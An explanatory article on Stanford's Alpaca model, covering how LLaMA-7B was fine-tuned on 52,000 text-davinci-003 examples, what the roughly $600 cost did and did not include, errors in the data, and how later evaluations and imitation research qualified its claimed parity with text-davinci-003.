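# Stanford Alpaca: LLaMA fine-tuned on text-davinci-003 outputs for about $600

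## What Alpaca was and what it was built from

Alpaca is a language model that Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released on 13 March 2023. Five students, Rohan Taori, Ishaan Gulrajani, Tianyi Zhang, Yann Dubois and Xuechen Li, made it with three advisers, Carlos Guestrin, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They started from LLaMA-7B, a Meta model that could only continue text, and trained it further on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The team put the cost at under $600 and reported that Alpaca performed about as well as text-davinci-003 in a small comparison.

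Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues built Alpaca for research. In *Alpaca*, the blog post that announced the model, they noted that many people already used systems such as ChatGPT for work, although these systems still produced false statements, stereotypes and toxic language. Academics who wanted to study such faults had "no easily accessible model that comes close in capabilities" to closed ones like text-davinci-003. Alpaca was meant to fill that gap with a model small enough for a university lab to retrain and examine. The team published its training recipe and data at once and opened a public demo. It planned to release the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, after hearing from Meta.

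Taori and colleagues saw two obstacles for a lab on an academic budget, both of which other people's work had removed. The lab needed a strong pretrained model and good examples of instructions with their answers.

### Why a base model needs further training

A base model learns only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. It treats an instruction as text to continue, and the most likely continuation may not be an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) illustrated the problem with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, the company's base model, produced four more requests of the same kind, the first of them to explain the theory of gravity to a 6-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, compared this to guessing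 a pattern in text from a random web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, answered the prompt by explaining that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

Base models can sometimes follow instructions. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that the largest LLaMA model could follow basic instructions without any extra training. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt also helps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that human judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing and data used to train the base model.

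The simplest such training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations, each consisting of an instruction, sometimes an input for it to work on, and the output that the model should give. They join the instruction and input into a prompt x and adjust the weights to make the desired output, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, more probable. In symbols, training minimises

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …].

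This is still next-token prediction. The difference lies in the text, where an answer now always follows an instruction.

Supervised fine-tuning was the first of three stages in training InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built a set of roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. In the second stage, the contractors ranked the models' answers, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings. In the third, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. The Stanford team carried out only the first stage, using 52,000 answers generated by text-davinci-003 rather than written by contractors.

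### LLaMA-7B

Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained LLaMA in four sizes, using only publicly available text. The smallest, LLaMA-7B, has 6.7 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 1.0 trillion tokens. Two collections of web pages, English CommonCrawl and C4, supplied 67% and 15% of the training data. GitHub code, Wikipedia and books made up 4.5% each, scientific papers 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%.

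A trillion tokens was a lot for a model of this size. An influential earlier rule for allocating training compute recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model. Touvron and colleagues cared more about the cost of running the trained model, and they found that a 7-billion-parameter model kept improving even beyond a trillion tokens. Training on more data gave Stanford a small, fairly capable model to start from.

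Meta used 82,432 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s to train LLaMA-7B, about 3,400 times the 24 chip-hours needed to fine-tune it into Alpaca.

The Stanford students started with LLaMA-7B, a model that handled ordinary language well but had far less academic knowledge than larger LLaMA models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 35.1%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and 63.4% for the largest LLaMA. Guessing would give about 25%. LLaMA-7B came much closer to GPT-3 on two tests of everyday reasoning, scoring 76.1% against 78.9% on HellaSwag and 70.1% against 70.2% on WinoGrande.

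### text-davinci-003

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022 as a successor to the first InstructGPT models. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, the previous model had learned from human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, while the new one went through the full process with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the human feedback and so had an interest in the result, but its own tests were mixed. The new model was much better at classifying reviews without examples but slightly worse when given examples, and its answers were about 65% longer. Leike, quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, said that people rated the model more highly although it was not fundamentally more capable.

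Nobody outside OpenAI could download text-davinci-003. Customers paid to send it text through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another, and received text back. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, gives the price as $20 per million tokens and the shutdown date as 4 January 2024. Researchers can still use the examples that the Stanford team published, but they can no longer generate new ones with the same model.

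### Self-Instruct

Alpaca's method for obtaining examples came from *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). Human-written data was expensive and tended to cover the same familiar tasks, so the researchers had a language model write the data instead. They used plain GPT-3, which could not reliably follow instructions, and got it to produce instructions and answers by giving it patterns to continue.

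The researchers and their labmates first wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. Every request to GPT-3 opened with the words "Come up with a series of tasks", listed eight instructions, and ended with the label for a ninth. GPT-3 continued the list with up to seven new instructions per request. This step relied on the same tendency that spoils the moon-landing prompt, which is to follow one request with more requests. Six of the eight listed instructions came from the human-written seeds, and two were ones GPT-3 had generated earlier, which added variety.

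Next, Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with 31 labelled examples to identify which of the new instructions were classification tasks, meaning tasks with a small set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for the instructions. For most tasks it wrote the input first, but for classification tasks that order gave lopsided data. For example, when the instruction was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences that had none. For classification tasks, they therefore had GPT-3 list the possible answers first and then write an input to match each.

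Filters removed poor or repetitive material. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is usually 2L/(m + n), which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts.

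If the pool already contains the instruction "Write an essay about school safety", the filter rejects "Write an essay about road safety", which shares five of its six words in the same order and scores 10/12, or 0.83. "Write a poem about school safety" shares four, scores 0.67 and passes. The score doesn't account for meaning, so "Compose an essay on safety in schools" also passes, at 0.46, even though it asks for the same essay. Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, examples with identical inputs but different outputs, and outputs that repeated the input.

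Repeating this loop gave 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, an instance being one output together with its input, if it has one. OpenAI charged about $600 for generating the data and another $338 for fine-tuning GPT-3 on it. (The resemblance to Alpaca's price is a coincidence, since Alpaca's figure covers data and training together.)

Close to half of the examples had some fault. One of the researchers checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance for each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases and the input suited it in 79%, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. All the parts were valid in 54%. That last figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and it depends on the judgement of one person, who had helped design the method.

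GPT-3 still improved greatly. Its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100 on a benchmark of 119 unfamiliar language tasks, which scores answers by their ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model, text-davinci-001, scored 40.8. Some of GPT-3's gain probably came from learning where to stop, since the untuned model often ran on with irrelevant and repetitive text. Wang and colleagues suggested that even faulty examples helped because most had the right format or were partly correct. They also found that human ratings nearly stopped improving after about 16,000 instructions. Both observations fit OpenAI's view that this kind of training mainly brings out what a base model can already do.

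### From self-training to imitation

Self-Instruct fine-tuned GPT-3 on instruction data that GPT-3 itself had generated. For Alpaca, the Stanford team kept the 175 seed tasks and simplified the procedure, but generated the data with text-davinci-003, which already followed instructions well. They then used the data to fine-tune LLaMA, a smaller model from Meta.

Wang and colleagues had already tried part of this change. They kept their generated instructions and inputs, had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the outputs, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the new outputs. This model did 10% better in human evaluation than the one trained on GPT-3's own outputs. The result was good evidence that training on a stronger model's outputs would help, although they fine-tuned the full-sized GPT-3, which is much larger than LLaMA-7B.

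Wang and colleagues called that experiment a distillation, a word that originally had a narrower meaning. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large one assigned to every possible answer. The large network gives each option k a score sₖ, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

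pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ).

The temperature τ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, which makes differences among the unlikely options easier to see. The student learns to match these softened probabilities, usually along with the correct answers.

Probabilities carry more information than a single answer. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that when a teacher gives several labels a high probability for one image, the image lies near the border between them. The same holds for text. Suppose a teacher gives "1969" a 60% chance of being the next word and "July" a 30% chance. A student trained to match the probabilities learns both numbers, while training on a written answer gives it only the word the teacher happened to produce.

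Alpaca learned in the second way, which *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) calls model imitation. Someone collects a closed model's answers through its API and fine-tunes another model on them, without access to the closed model's weights, training data or next-token probabilities. The Stanford team would have found full probabilities awkward to use anyway, because LLaMA and OpenAI's models split text into tokens differently.

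The terms overlap in practice. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) used "distillation" for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a more convenient one, which would include Alpaca. Gudibande and colleagues also count Self-Instruct among the attempts to imitate OpenAI's best systems. "Imitation" describes Alpaca better, since the main Self-Instruct experiment had no stronger model to copy. Alpaca's training did transfer results of OpenAI's work with human raters to another developer's model, but only what 52,000 written answers could convey.

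## How the data and the model were made, and what $600 paid for

Taori and colleagues spent most of the $600 on data. OpenAI charged them less than $500 to generate 52,002 examples, and renting the chips to fine-tune LLaMA-7B on those examples cost less than $100.

### Generating the examples

The project's README, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists five changes to Self-Instruct. The most important was to replace davinci, the GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-003, which produced better text. OpenAI charged the same price per token for both.

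Self-Instruct had given GPT-3 a list to continue, but text-davinci-003 could follow instructions, so the team also wrote a new prompt that stated what they wanted. In the prompt (mulanos.cn hosts a copy), they asked for "a set of 20 diverse task instructions" that used different verbs, mixed questions with commands and covered several types of task. A language model also had to be able to carry them out, which ruled out making pictures or waking someone at 5 pm.

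Asking for 20 tasks at once saved money because OpenAI charged for the prompt as well as the reply, and one prompt now served many tasks. Each reply could add at most 16 new tasks, however. The generation script, tatsu-lab's *batch_selfinstruct_generate.py*, filled the first three places on the list with randomly chosen seed tasks, including their inputs and outputs, and stopped the reply before the 20th task. The script drew its examples only from the human-written seeds, whereas Self-Instruct had also used some tasks generated by GPT-3.

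The team also stopped treating classification tasks separately. Self-Instruct used further requests to sort the tasks and fill in their inputs and outputs, whereas text-davinci-003 wrote the instruction, input and output together. This was simpler and cheaper, but it removed Self-Instruct's protection against unbalanced classification data.

The team generated one instance for each instruction. According to the README, Self-Instruct generated two or three, but the totals Wang and colleagues published work out to about 1.6 per instruction.

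The script then rejected instructions that had three words or fewer, had more than 150 words, or contained words such as "image", "video", "map" or "music". It also rejected instructions that began with "Write a program", because the model kept adding that phrase to existing instructions, which made it unclear whether the answer should be a program or the program's result. Like Self-Instruct, it set a ROUGE-L limit of 0.7 on similarity to earlier instructions.

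None of these rules checked whether the output was correct. The script could damage a good answer, because it ended a reply wherever the characters "20." appeared. A sentence ending in "2020." would stop the whole reply, and the script would keep the unfinished answer as a normal example.

### What a record looks like

Each record has an instruction, an input and an output. The input is empty in about 60% of records. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, reprinted some of the dataset's records, including this one:

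| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Classify the item as either animal or vegetable. |
| Input | Banana |
| Output | Animal: No, it's a vegetable. |

For training, the team placed each record in a fixed template. The template opens with "Below is an instruction that describes a task", mentions the input, and asks for a suitable response. The instruction, input and response follow under separate headings. Records without an input use a shorter version that leaves out the input heading and the mention of an input. The public demo always used the shorter version and put everything the user typed under the instruction heading.

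### Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B

The prompt for this supervised fine-tuning was the filled-in template up to the response heading. Training on the banana record made the model more likely to answer "Animal: No, it's a vegetable". The procedure doesn't separate good answers from bad ones, so the model learns from both.

The team trained the model for three epochs, or passes through the dataset. The batch size was 128, so the code averaged the adjustments calculated from 128 examples before changing the weights. With 52,002 examples, one epoch took about 406 updates and the full run took about 1,219. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change, was 2 × 10⁻⁵. In the published training command, it rises to that value over the first 3% of updates and then gradually falls. The code cut off each example after 512 tokens, counting the prompt and output together.

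Memory was a bigger problem than the number of updates. LLaMA-7B has roughly 7 billion weights, and the usual way of training stores four numbers for each one:

- the weight itself
- its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error
- a running average of recent gradients
- a running average of their squares, which helps to set the size of the next change

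Each number takes 4 bytes, so the total is 7 billion × 4 × 4 bytes, or 112 gigabytes (GB). The Nvidia A100 chips the team used had 80 GB each. This total excludes the intermediate results that a chip must hold while it processes a batch.

The team solved this with sharding, which divides the stored numbers among several chips. With eight chips, each permanently holds an eighth of the total, or about 14 GB. The chips work on different examples at the same time. When they reach a layer of the model, they send one another their parts of that layer's weights, do the calculation and delete the copies they received. Afterwards they combine their gradients, and each chip updates only the weights it stores. Exchanging data takes extra time, but no chip has to hold the whole 112 GB.

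The README also suggests saving memory by moving some of the numbers to the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower, or by using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The team estimated that LoRA would reduce the requirement to about 28 GB.

### What the $600 covered

The 52,002 examples cost under $500 in total, or less than a cent each. At OpenAI's price of $20 per million tokens, $500 would buy 25 million tokens, or about 480 for each example the team kept. Those tokens had to cover the prompts and the rejected examples too.

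These figures don't clearly show a saving over Self-Instruct. Wang and colleagues paid about 0.73 cents per instance, while Alpaca's 52,002 examples cost at most $500, or 0.96 cents each. Alpaca's examples may have been longer, and the simplified method probably saved more per token of useful text than per example.

Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s, or 24 chip-hours, so it would cost less than $100 only at a price below $4.17 per chip-hour. Taori and colleagues said that most cloud providers would charge less than $100 for the run. But Chen and colleagues quoted a price of $40.96 an hour for a machine with eight A100s on Amazon's cloud service. Three hours at that price would have cost about $123, which could have pushed the total slightly above $600.

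The Stanford team also said that the training could be made more efficient, and Chen and colleagues showed that it could. They repeated it with the same main settings in 80 minutes on four chips, which they priced at $27.31. But even free training would have left most of Alpaca's cost, because at least four-fifths of the budget went to OpenAI if the data cost close to $500.

### What the $600 left out

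Meta had already paid for the largest part of the work. At a rental price of $4.17 per chip-hour, the final training run for LLaMA-7B alone would have cost about $340,000. Touvron and colleagues estimated that Meta used 2,048 A100s for about five months to develop the whole LLaMA family. If the chips ran continuously, that comes to more than 7 million chip-hours, or around $30 million at the same price. Meta may have paid much less per hour than a cloud customer, so these figures are only a rough guide.

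OpenAI had paid to develop text-davinci-003, including the human feedback used to train it. The Stanford team paid by the token to use the finished model and needed only a small amount of text from it. The team could also reuse Self-Instruct's human-written seed tasks for free.

The figure also omits the work of the five students and three advisers. It covers one fine-tuning run, which the team called the "initial run" in its announcement without saying how many others there were. The team also fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, using five epochs and half the learning rate, but did not include that cost in the total.

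The $600 is therefore best understood as the cost of the last step. The figure is useful to someone who already has a base model and access to a stronger model's answers, as many researchers did in March 2023, but it is a poor guide to the cost of creating those models' abilities from scratch.

Nobody can now repeat the data generation exactly. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would retire text-davinci-003, and recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model "trained similarly", as a replacement. It later scheduled the replacement's shutdown for 28 September 2026, and by November the model was no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. The script also chose seed tasks and sampled the model's replies at random, so a second run would have produced different examples even in 2023. Researchers therefore can't find out how much Alpaca's performance depended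 on those 52,002 answers in particular.

### Errors in the data

Users started correcting the dataset within days. Gene Ruebsamen, a software engineer, created a repository for a cleaned version on 21 March 2023, eight days after Alpaca's release, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. SourcePulse's *AlpacaDataCleaned* lists problems including invented information, wrong answers, empty outputs and records that combined several instructions.

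Some of these errors came from the way the script worked. The keyword filter was supposed to remove tasks that a text model could not do, but "Design a company logo" contained none of the forbidden words, so it stayed in the dataset with a tag indicating no output in place of an answer. "Design a poster to advertise a product" also got through, and its recorded answer was "No output required." A model trained on such records learns that these are acceptable replies.

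The original dataset is still easy to use by accident. Ruebsamen's repository was active as recently as March 2026, but the Alpaca loaders in two training libraries, PyTorch's torchtune (*torchtune.datasets.alpaca_dataset*) and Oumi, load Stanford's uncorrected version by default. With torchtune's default settings, the model is also trained to predict the prompt, not just the output. Two models described as "trained on Alpaca" may therefore have been trained differently.

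### Training on fewer examples

Cleaning 52,002 records by hand is slow, so Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 records that scored at least 4.5, which was 18% of the dataset. They then trained LLaMA on these records with Alpaca's settings and called the resulting model AlpaGasus.

GPT-4 compared AlpaGasus with the original Alpaca on 730 prompts from four test sets. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, since AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first. AlpaGasus did better on all four sets, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. In a smaller test of the 13-billion-parameter models, three people compared answers to 160 prompts. AlpaGasus won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64.

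AlpaGasus also beat a model trained on 9,000 records picked at random, so part of the benefit came from choosing the right records. But discarding data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 40.9% to 38.8%. AlpaGasus's gains on tests of reasoning, reading and coding were all less than one percentage point. The filter also removed 88% of the records that mentioned common programming languages, and AlpaGasus showed no advantage on coding tasks in GPT-4's comparisons.

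ChatGPT's scores are a poor estimate of how many records were wrong. ChatGPT gave 4.0 to a reasonable comparison of commercial and investment banks, mainly because the answer could have been more detailed. It gave the banana record 2.0 on the grounds that the answer had called a banana an animal, although the answer, though confused, settled on "vegetable". Chen and colleagues showed that the scores were useful for selecting training data, but they did not show that the other 82% of the dataset was bad.

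Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, used an even simpler way to choose records. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, LLaMA's successor, on the 1,000 Alpaca records with the longest answers. With either GPT-4 or Google's PaLM-2 as the judge, this model beat one trained on all 52,002 records and one trained on the 1,000 records with the highest ChatGPT scores. Human judges also preferred it to the model trained on all the records, in 71% of 425 judgements.

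ChatGPT had given most of the long answers only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have thrown them out. This makes it difficult to say what a good training example is. Judges may have preferred the model trained on long answers simply because they like long answers. To test this, Zhao and colleagues forced the other models to write more before they could stop, but that might only have added padding. In a fairer test, they used a different base model, Mistral-7B, and asked the version trained on the full dataset to write in several paragraphs. Its answers then averaged 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the version trained on long answers, but both AI judges still preferred the version trained on long answers. The human judges were also told to ignore length. Length bias probably doesn't explain the whole result.

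Rewriting the answers improved the model more than selecting among them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of the much stronger GPT-4-Turbo, the Llama-2-7B model trained on the full dataset had a win rate of 2.74%. Using only the 1,000 longest answers raised this to 3.16%. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise and rewrite those 1,000 answers before training, the win rate rose to 6.00%. The Stanford group's own follow-up project, AlpacaFarm, also found that 10,000 examples worked about as well as 52,000. Most of the money spent generating Alpaca's data seems to have bought more examples than the model needed, and better answers for a small number of examples would have helped more.

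## How close Alpaca came to text-davinci-003

The claim that Alpaca performed about as well as text-davinci-003 came from 179 judgements. The five students on the Stanford team gave both models the same prompts and compared the answers without knowing which model had written each one. Taori and colleagues reported that the students preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. In larger tests, judges clearly preferred text-davinci-003, although Alpaca did far better than the LLaMA model it started from.

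### The 90 to 89 result

The prompts came from the Self-Instruct evaluation set, 252 instructions that Wang and colleagues had collected for everyday uses such as email, social media and productivity tools. Each prompt was a single request, so the comparison didn't cover multi-turn conversations.

Alpaca's win rate was 90/179, or 50.3%. If the judgements were independent, the standard error is

√(0.503 × 0.497 / 179) = 0.037,

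or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 43% to 58%. That rules out a very lopsided preference but not a moderate one. Narrowing the range to two points on either side would have taken about 2,400 comparisons.

Taori and colleagues did not explain what happened to the other 73 instructions. If the students called them ties, Alpaca's answer was at least as good in 163 of 252 comparisons (65%), which strengthens the case for similarity. If the students skipped them, the result depends on which ones they skipped.

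Hiding the models' names kept the students from simply favouring their own model, but they had been trying Alpaca out interactively and may have recognised some of its answers.

The choice of prompts may have helped Alpaca too. Its training instructions were generated from seed tasks written by the Self-Instruct team, which also wrote the test prompts, so the test probably resembled the training data. The prompts were also poor at separating strong models from weak ones. The Stanford group later built AlpacaEval, a benchmark that combines five sets of prompts. When the group checked how well 80 prompts from each set could distinguish pairs of models, the Self-Instruct prompts did worst.

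Taori and colleagues called their evaluation preliminary and limited in scale and diversity. They also listed toxic language, stereotypes and hallucination (stating false information as fact) among Alpaca's faults. Hallucination seemed common "even compared to text-davinci-003". In one example, Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, but Dodoma replaced it as the capital in 1974.

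### A larger test by the same group

All five students worked on a bigger comparison later that year, in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). *AlpacaFarm* mainly studied how to train models with human feedback, but it compared every model, including Alpaca, with text-davinci-003. It used 805 instructions, 252 from Self-Instruct and 553 from four other public sets. Models ranked much the same on these instructions as on real prompts from Alpaca's public demo.

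Crowdworkers judged the answers this time. The researchers tested 34 candidates and kept the 16 who agreed with the students' judgements more than 70% of the time.

| Model | Human win rate against text-davinci-003 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B trained on 10,000 Alpaca examples | 44.3% | 1.7 points |
| LLaMA-7B trained on all 52,000 (Alpaca) | 40.7% | 1.7 points |
| text-davinci-001 | 32.5% | 1.6 points |
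| LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning | 6.5% | 0.9 points |

Alpaca's 40.7% win rate is more than five standard errors below an even 50%, so these judges did prefer text-davinci-003. Fine-tuning still made a large difference, since untuned LLaMA won only 6.5% of its comparisons. Alpaca also did better than text-davinci-001, the early InstructGPT model.

Training on 52,000 examples gave a lower score than training on 10,000, but the difference probably isn't meaningful. It is about 1.5 standard errors, and the order reversed when Dubois and colleagues used language models as judges.

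The drop from 50.3% to 40.7% is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If Alpaca's true win rate had been the same in both tests, a gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time. But AlpacaFarm used different judges and more varied prompts, made the judges choose a winner even when the answers were nearly equal, and cut off both models' answers at 300 tokens. Any of these changes could have affected the result. The crowdworkers were also not fully independent of the Alpaca team, because the researchers had selected them for sharing the students' judgements.

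### The effect of longer answers

Alpaca did even worse on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 chose the better of two answers. It won 26.5% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

Alpaca scored lower on AlpacaEval than on AlpacaFarm partly because the evaluation had changed. For AlpacaEval, the group generated new text-davinci-003 answers without the 300-token limit, which made them longer, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. The benchmark also merged each instruction with its input, which removed a small advantage Alpaca had from training on examples that kept the two separate.

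In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and favoured answers with lists 69% of the time. An individual person agreed with the majority view of several people 65.7% of the time, and a rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with it almost as often, at 62.2%.

Another AlpacaFarm result shows how misleading win rates can be. Dubois and colleagues trained a LLaMA-7B model further with reinforcement learning on human preferences, and its win rate against text-davinci-003 rose to 55.1%, above ChatGPT's 52.9%. But the training had also increased the model's average answer from 278 characters to 637, while the researchers had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers short. On AlpacaEval, without that request, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons with text-davinci-003 and the LLaMA model won 44%.

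The group later corrected for answer length. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the judge's choice from the instruction, the model being tested and the difference in length between the answers, then used it to calculate the win rate with the length difference set to zero. This brought the rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on models' answers.

Correcting for length doesn't make a judge check facts. Dubois and colleagues expected each comparison to take a crowdworker no more than about a minute, and AlpacaEval's documentation warns that crowdworkers often favour style over accuracy. The leaderboard's maintainers also note that most of the instructions are simple. A high win rate therefore shows that people like a model's answers to easy requests, which a weaker model could achieve with less knowledge.

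### Style without knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues tested this possibility on their own models rather than on Alpaca. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations and answers, most of which users had posted online. This was several times more text than the Stanford team had bought from OpenAI.

About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. But training on more of ChatGPT's text barely raised the ratings, and it did not improve scores on tests of knowledge, coding or problem solving.

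On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, LLaMA-7B's score fell from 17 to 10 after imitation training, and LLaMA-13B's fell from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The researchers then tried a much narrower kind of imitation, training fresh copies of LLaMA on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test. This time LLaMA-7B scored 22 and LLaMA-13B scored 27.

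Some of this change in scores probably came from the form of the answers. The test gives credit only for an exact match with a short reference answer, so a correct fact inside a chatty sentence can score zero. Training on ChatGPT's conversations made LLaMA write at length, while training on the 6,000 targeted examples made it answer in a few words. Gudibande and colleagues also suspected that the conversational style was lowering the scores. But style can't easily explain why broad imitation didn't improve results on MMLU, where the model only chooses among given answers.

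Alpaca may do better on MMLU than untuned LLaMA-7B. Chen and colleagues measured a score for Alpaca about six points above the one Touvron and colleagues reported for LLaMA-7B. But the two teams ran their tests separately, so differences in procedure may account for the gap.

Gudibande and colleagues explained the mismatch between ratings and test scores by measuring style. They compared each model's answers with one ChatGPT answer to the same prompt, and used a second ChatGPT answer to show how much ChatGPT's own answers varied.

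| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

By these measures, the imitation model's answers resembled ChatGPT's almost as closely as ChatGPT's answers resembled each other. In one example, the researchers asked both models how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both answers opened with an overview, listed differences and closed with a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct while the imitation model's was completely wrong.

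Style is easier to learn than facts because almost every example displays it. A fact may appear in only one example, and learning it helps little with others. Like OpenAI, Gudibande and colleagues thought that fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model can already do. They argued that most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, which used roughly 1,000 times more data than imitation training.

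They also repeated a warning from other researchers that training a model on facts it doesn't know can encourage it to hallucinate. Suppose a base model has never learned the capital of Tanzania. Training it to answer "Dodoma" may teach it that fact, but may also teach it to guess confidently when asked for the capital of another country. Alpaca's answer of Dar es Salaam fits this account, although one error isn't enough to establish the cause.

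Copying a teacher model's style can still be useful. The imitation models produced less toxic text because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. Like Alpaca, they also followed instructions much better than their base models.

Gudibande and colleagues conceded several weaknesses. Some of the test questions might have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would exaggerate the gap. Their data collection was fairly simple, and more carefully chosen prompts might have improved the models more. They had also trained the models only on ChatGPT's text, when they could have used its feedback on the models' own answers instead.

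### What imitation has transferred since 2023

Later research has overturned one part of the 2023 conclusion by showing that imitation can greatly improve problem solving when the base model is strong and the teacher writes out its reasoning as well as its answer.

Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, two of Alpaca's advisers, helped produce an early example, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *s1* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning and answers written by a Google Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 8 of 30 problems to 15 (26.7% to 50.0%).

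The model solved 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. Whenever it produced the signal to stop reasoning, they replaced the signal with the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. The Gemini teacher solved 18.

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a confident tone doesn't raise the score. Training improved the model's answers, even though only 53.6% of the examples reached the correct solution. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

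Even so, 1,000 examples can't have taught the model much mathematics. It scored 84.0% on MATH500, another set of competition problems, before this training. The examples probably trained it to spend longer applying what it had already learned, which is close to the role Gudibande and colleagues gave fine-tuning.

Training on more examples can improve a model further. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on 800,000 examples from R1, a reasoning model that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported to be about as good at mathematics as OpenAI's o1. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1. A 7-billion-parameter model, the same size as Alpaca, scored 55.5%. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), small models improved more when trained on R1's examples than when trained with the same reinforcement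 learning as R1.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared the effects of training on reasoning and training on answers alone. Training Llama-3.2-3B on questions and answers alone raised its score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, from 0.76% to 3.43%. Training it on reasoning from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models raised the score to between 52% and 55%. The advantage was much smaller on the harder MATH test, where the model scored 11.25% with answers alone and between 12% and 16% with reasoning.

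Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes another drawback of imitation from text. The student model only sees solutions as the teacher would write them, so it gets no practice recovering from its own early mistakes, and the errors build up. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the solution and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it.

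Thinking Machines first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% by fine-tuning on more of the teacher's answers would have taken about 2 million prompts. But on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, so someone who can collect only a closed model's text can't use it.

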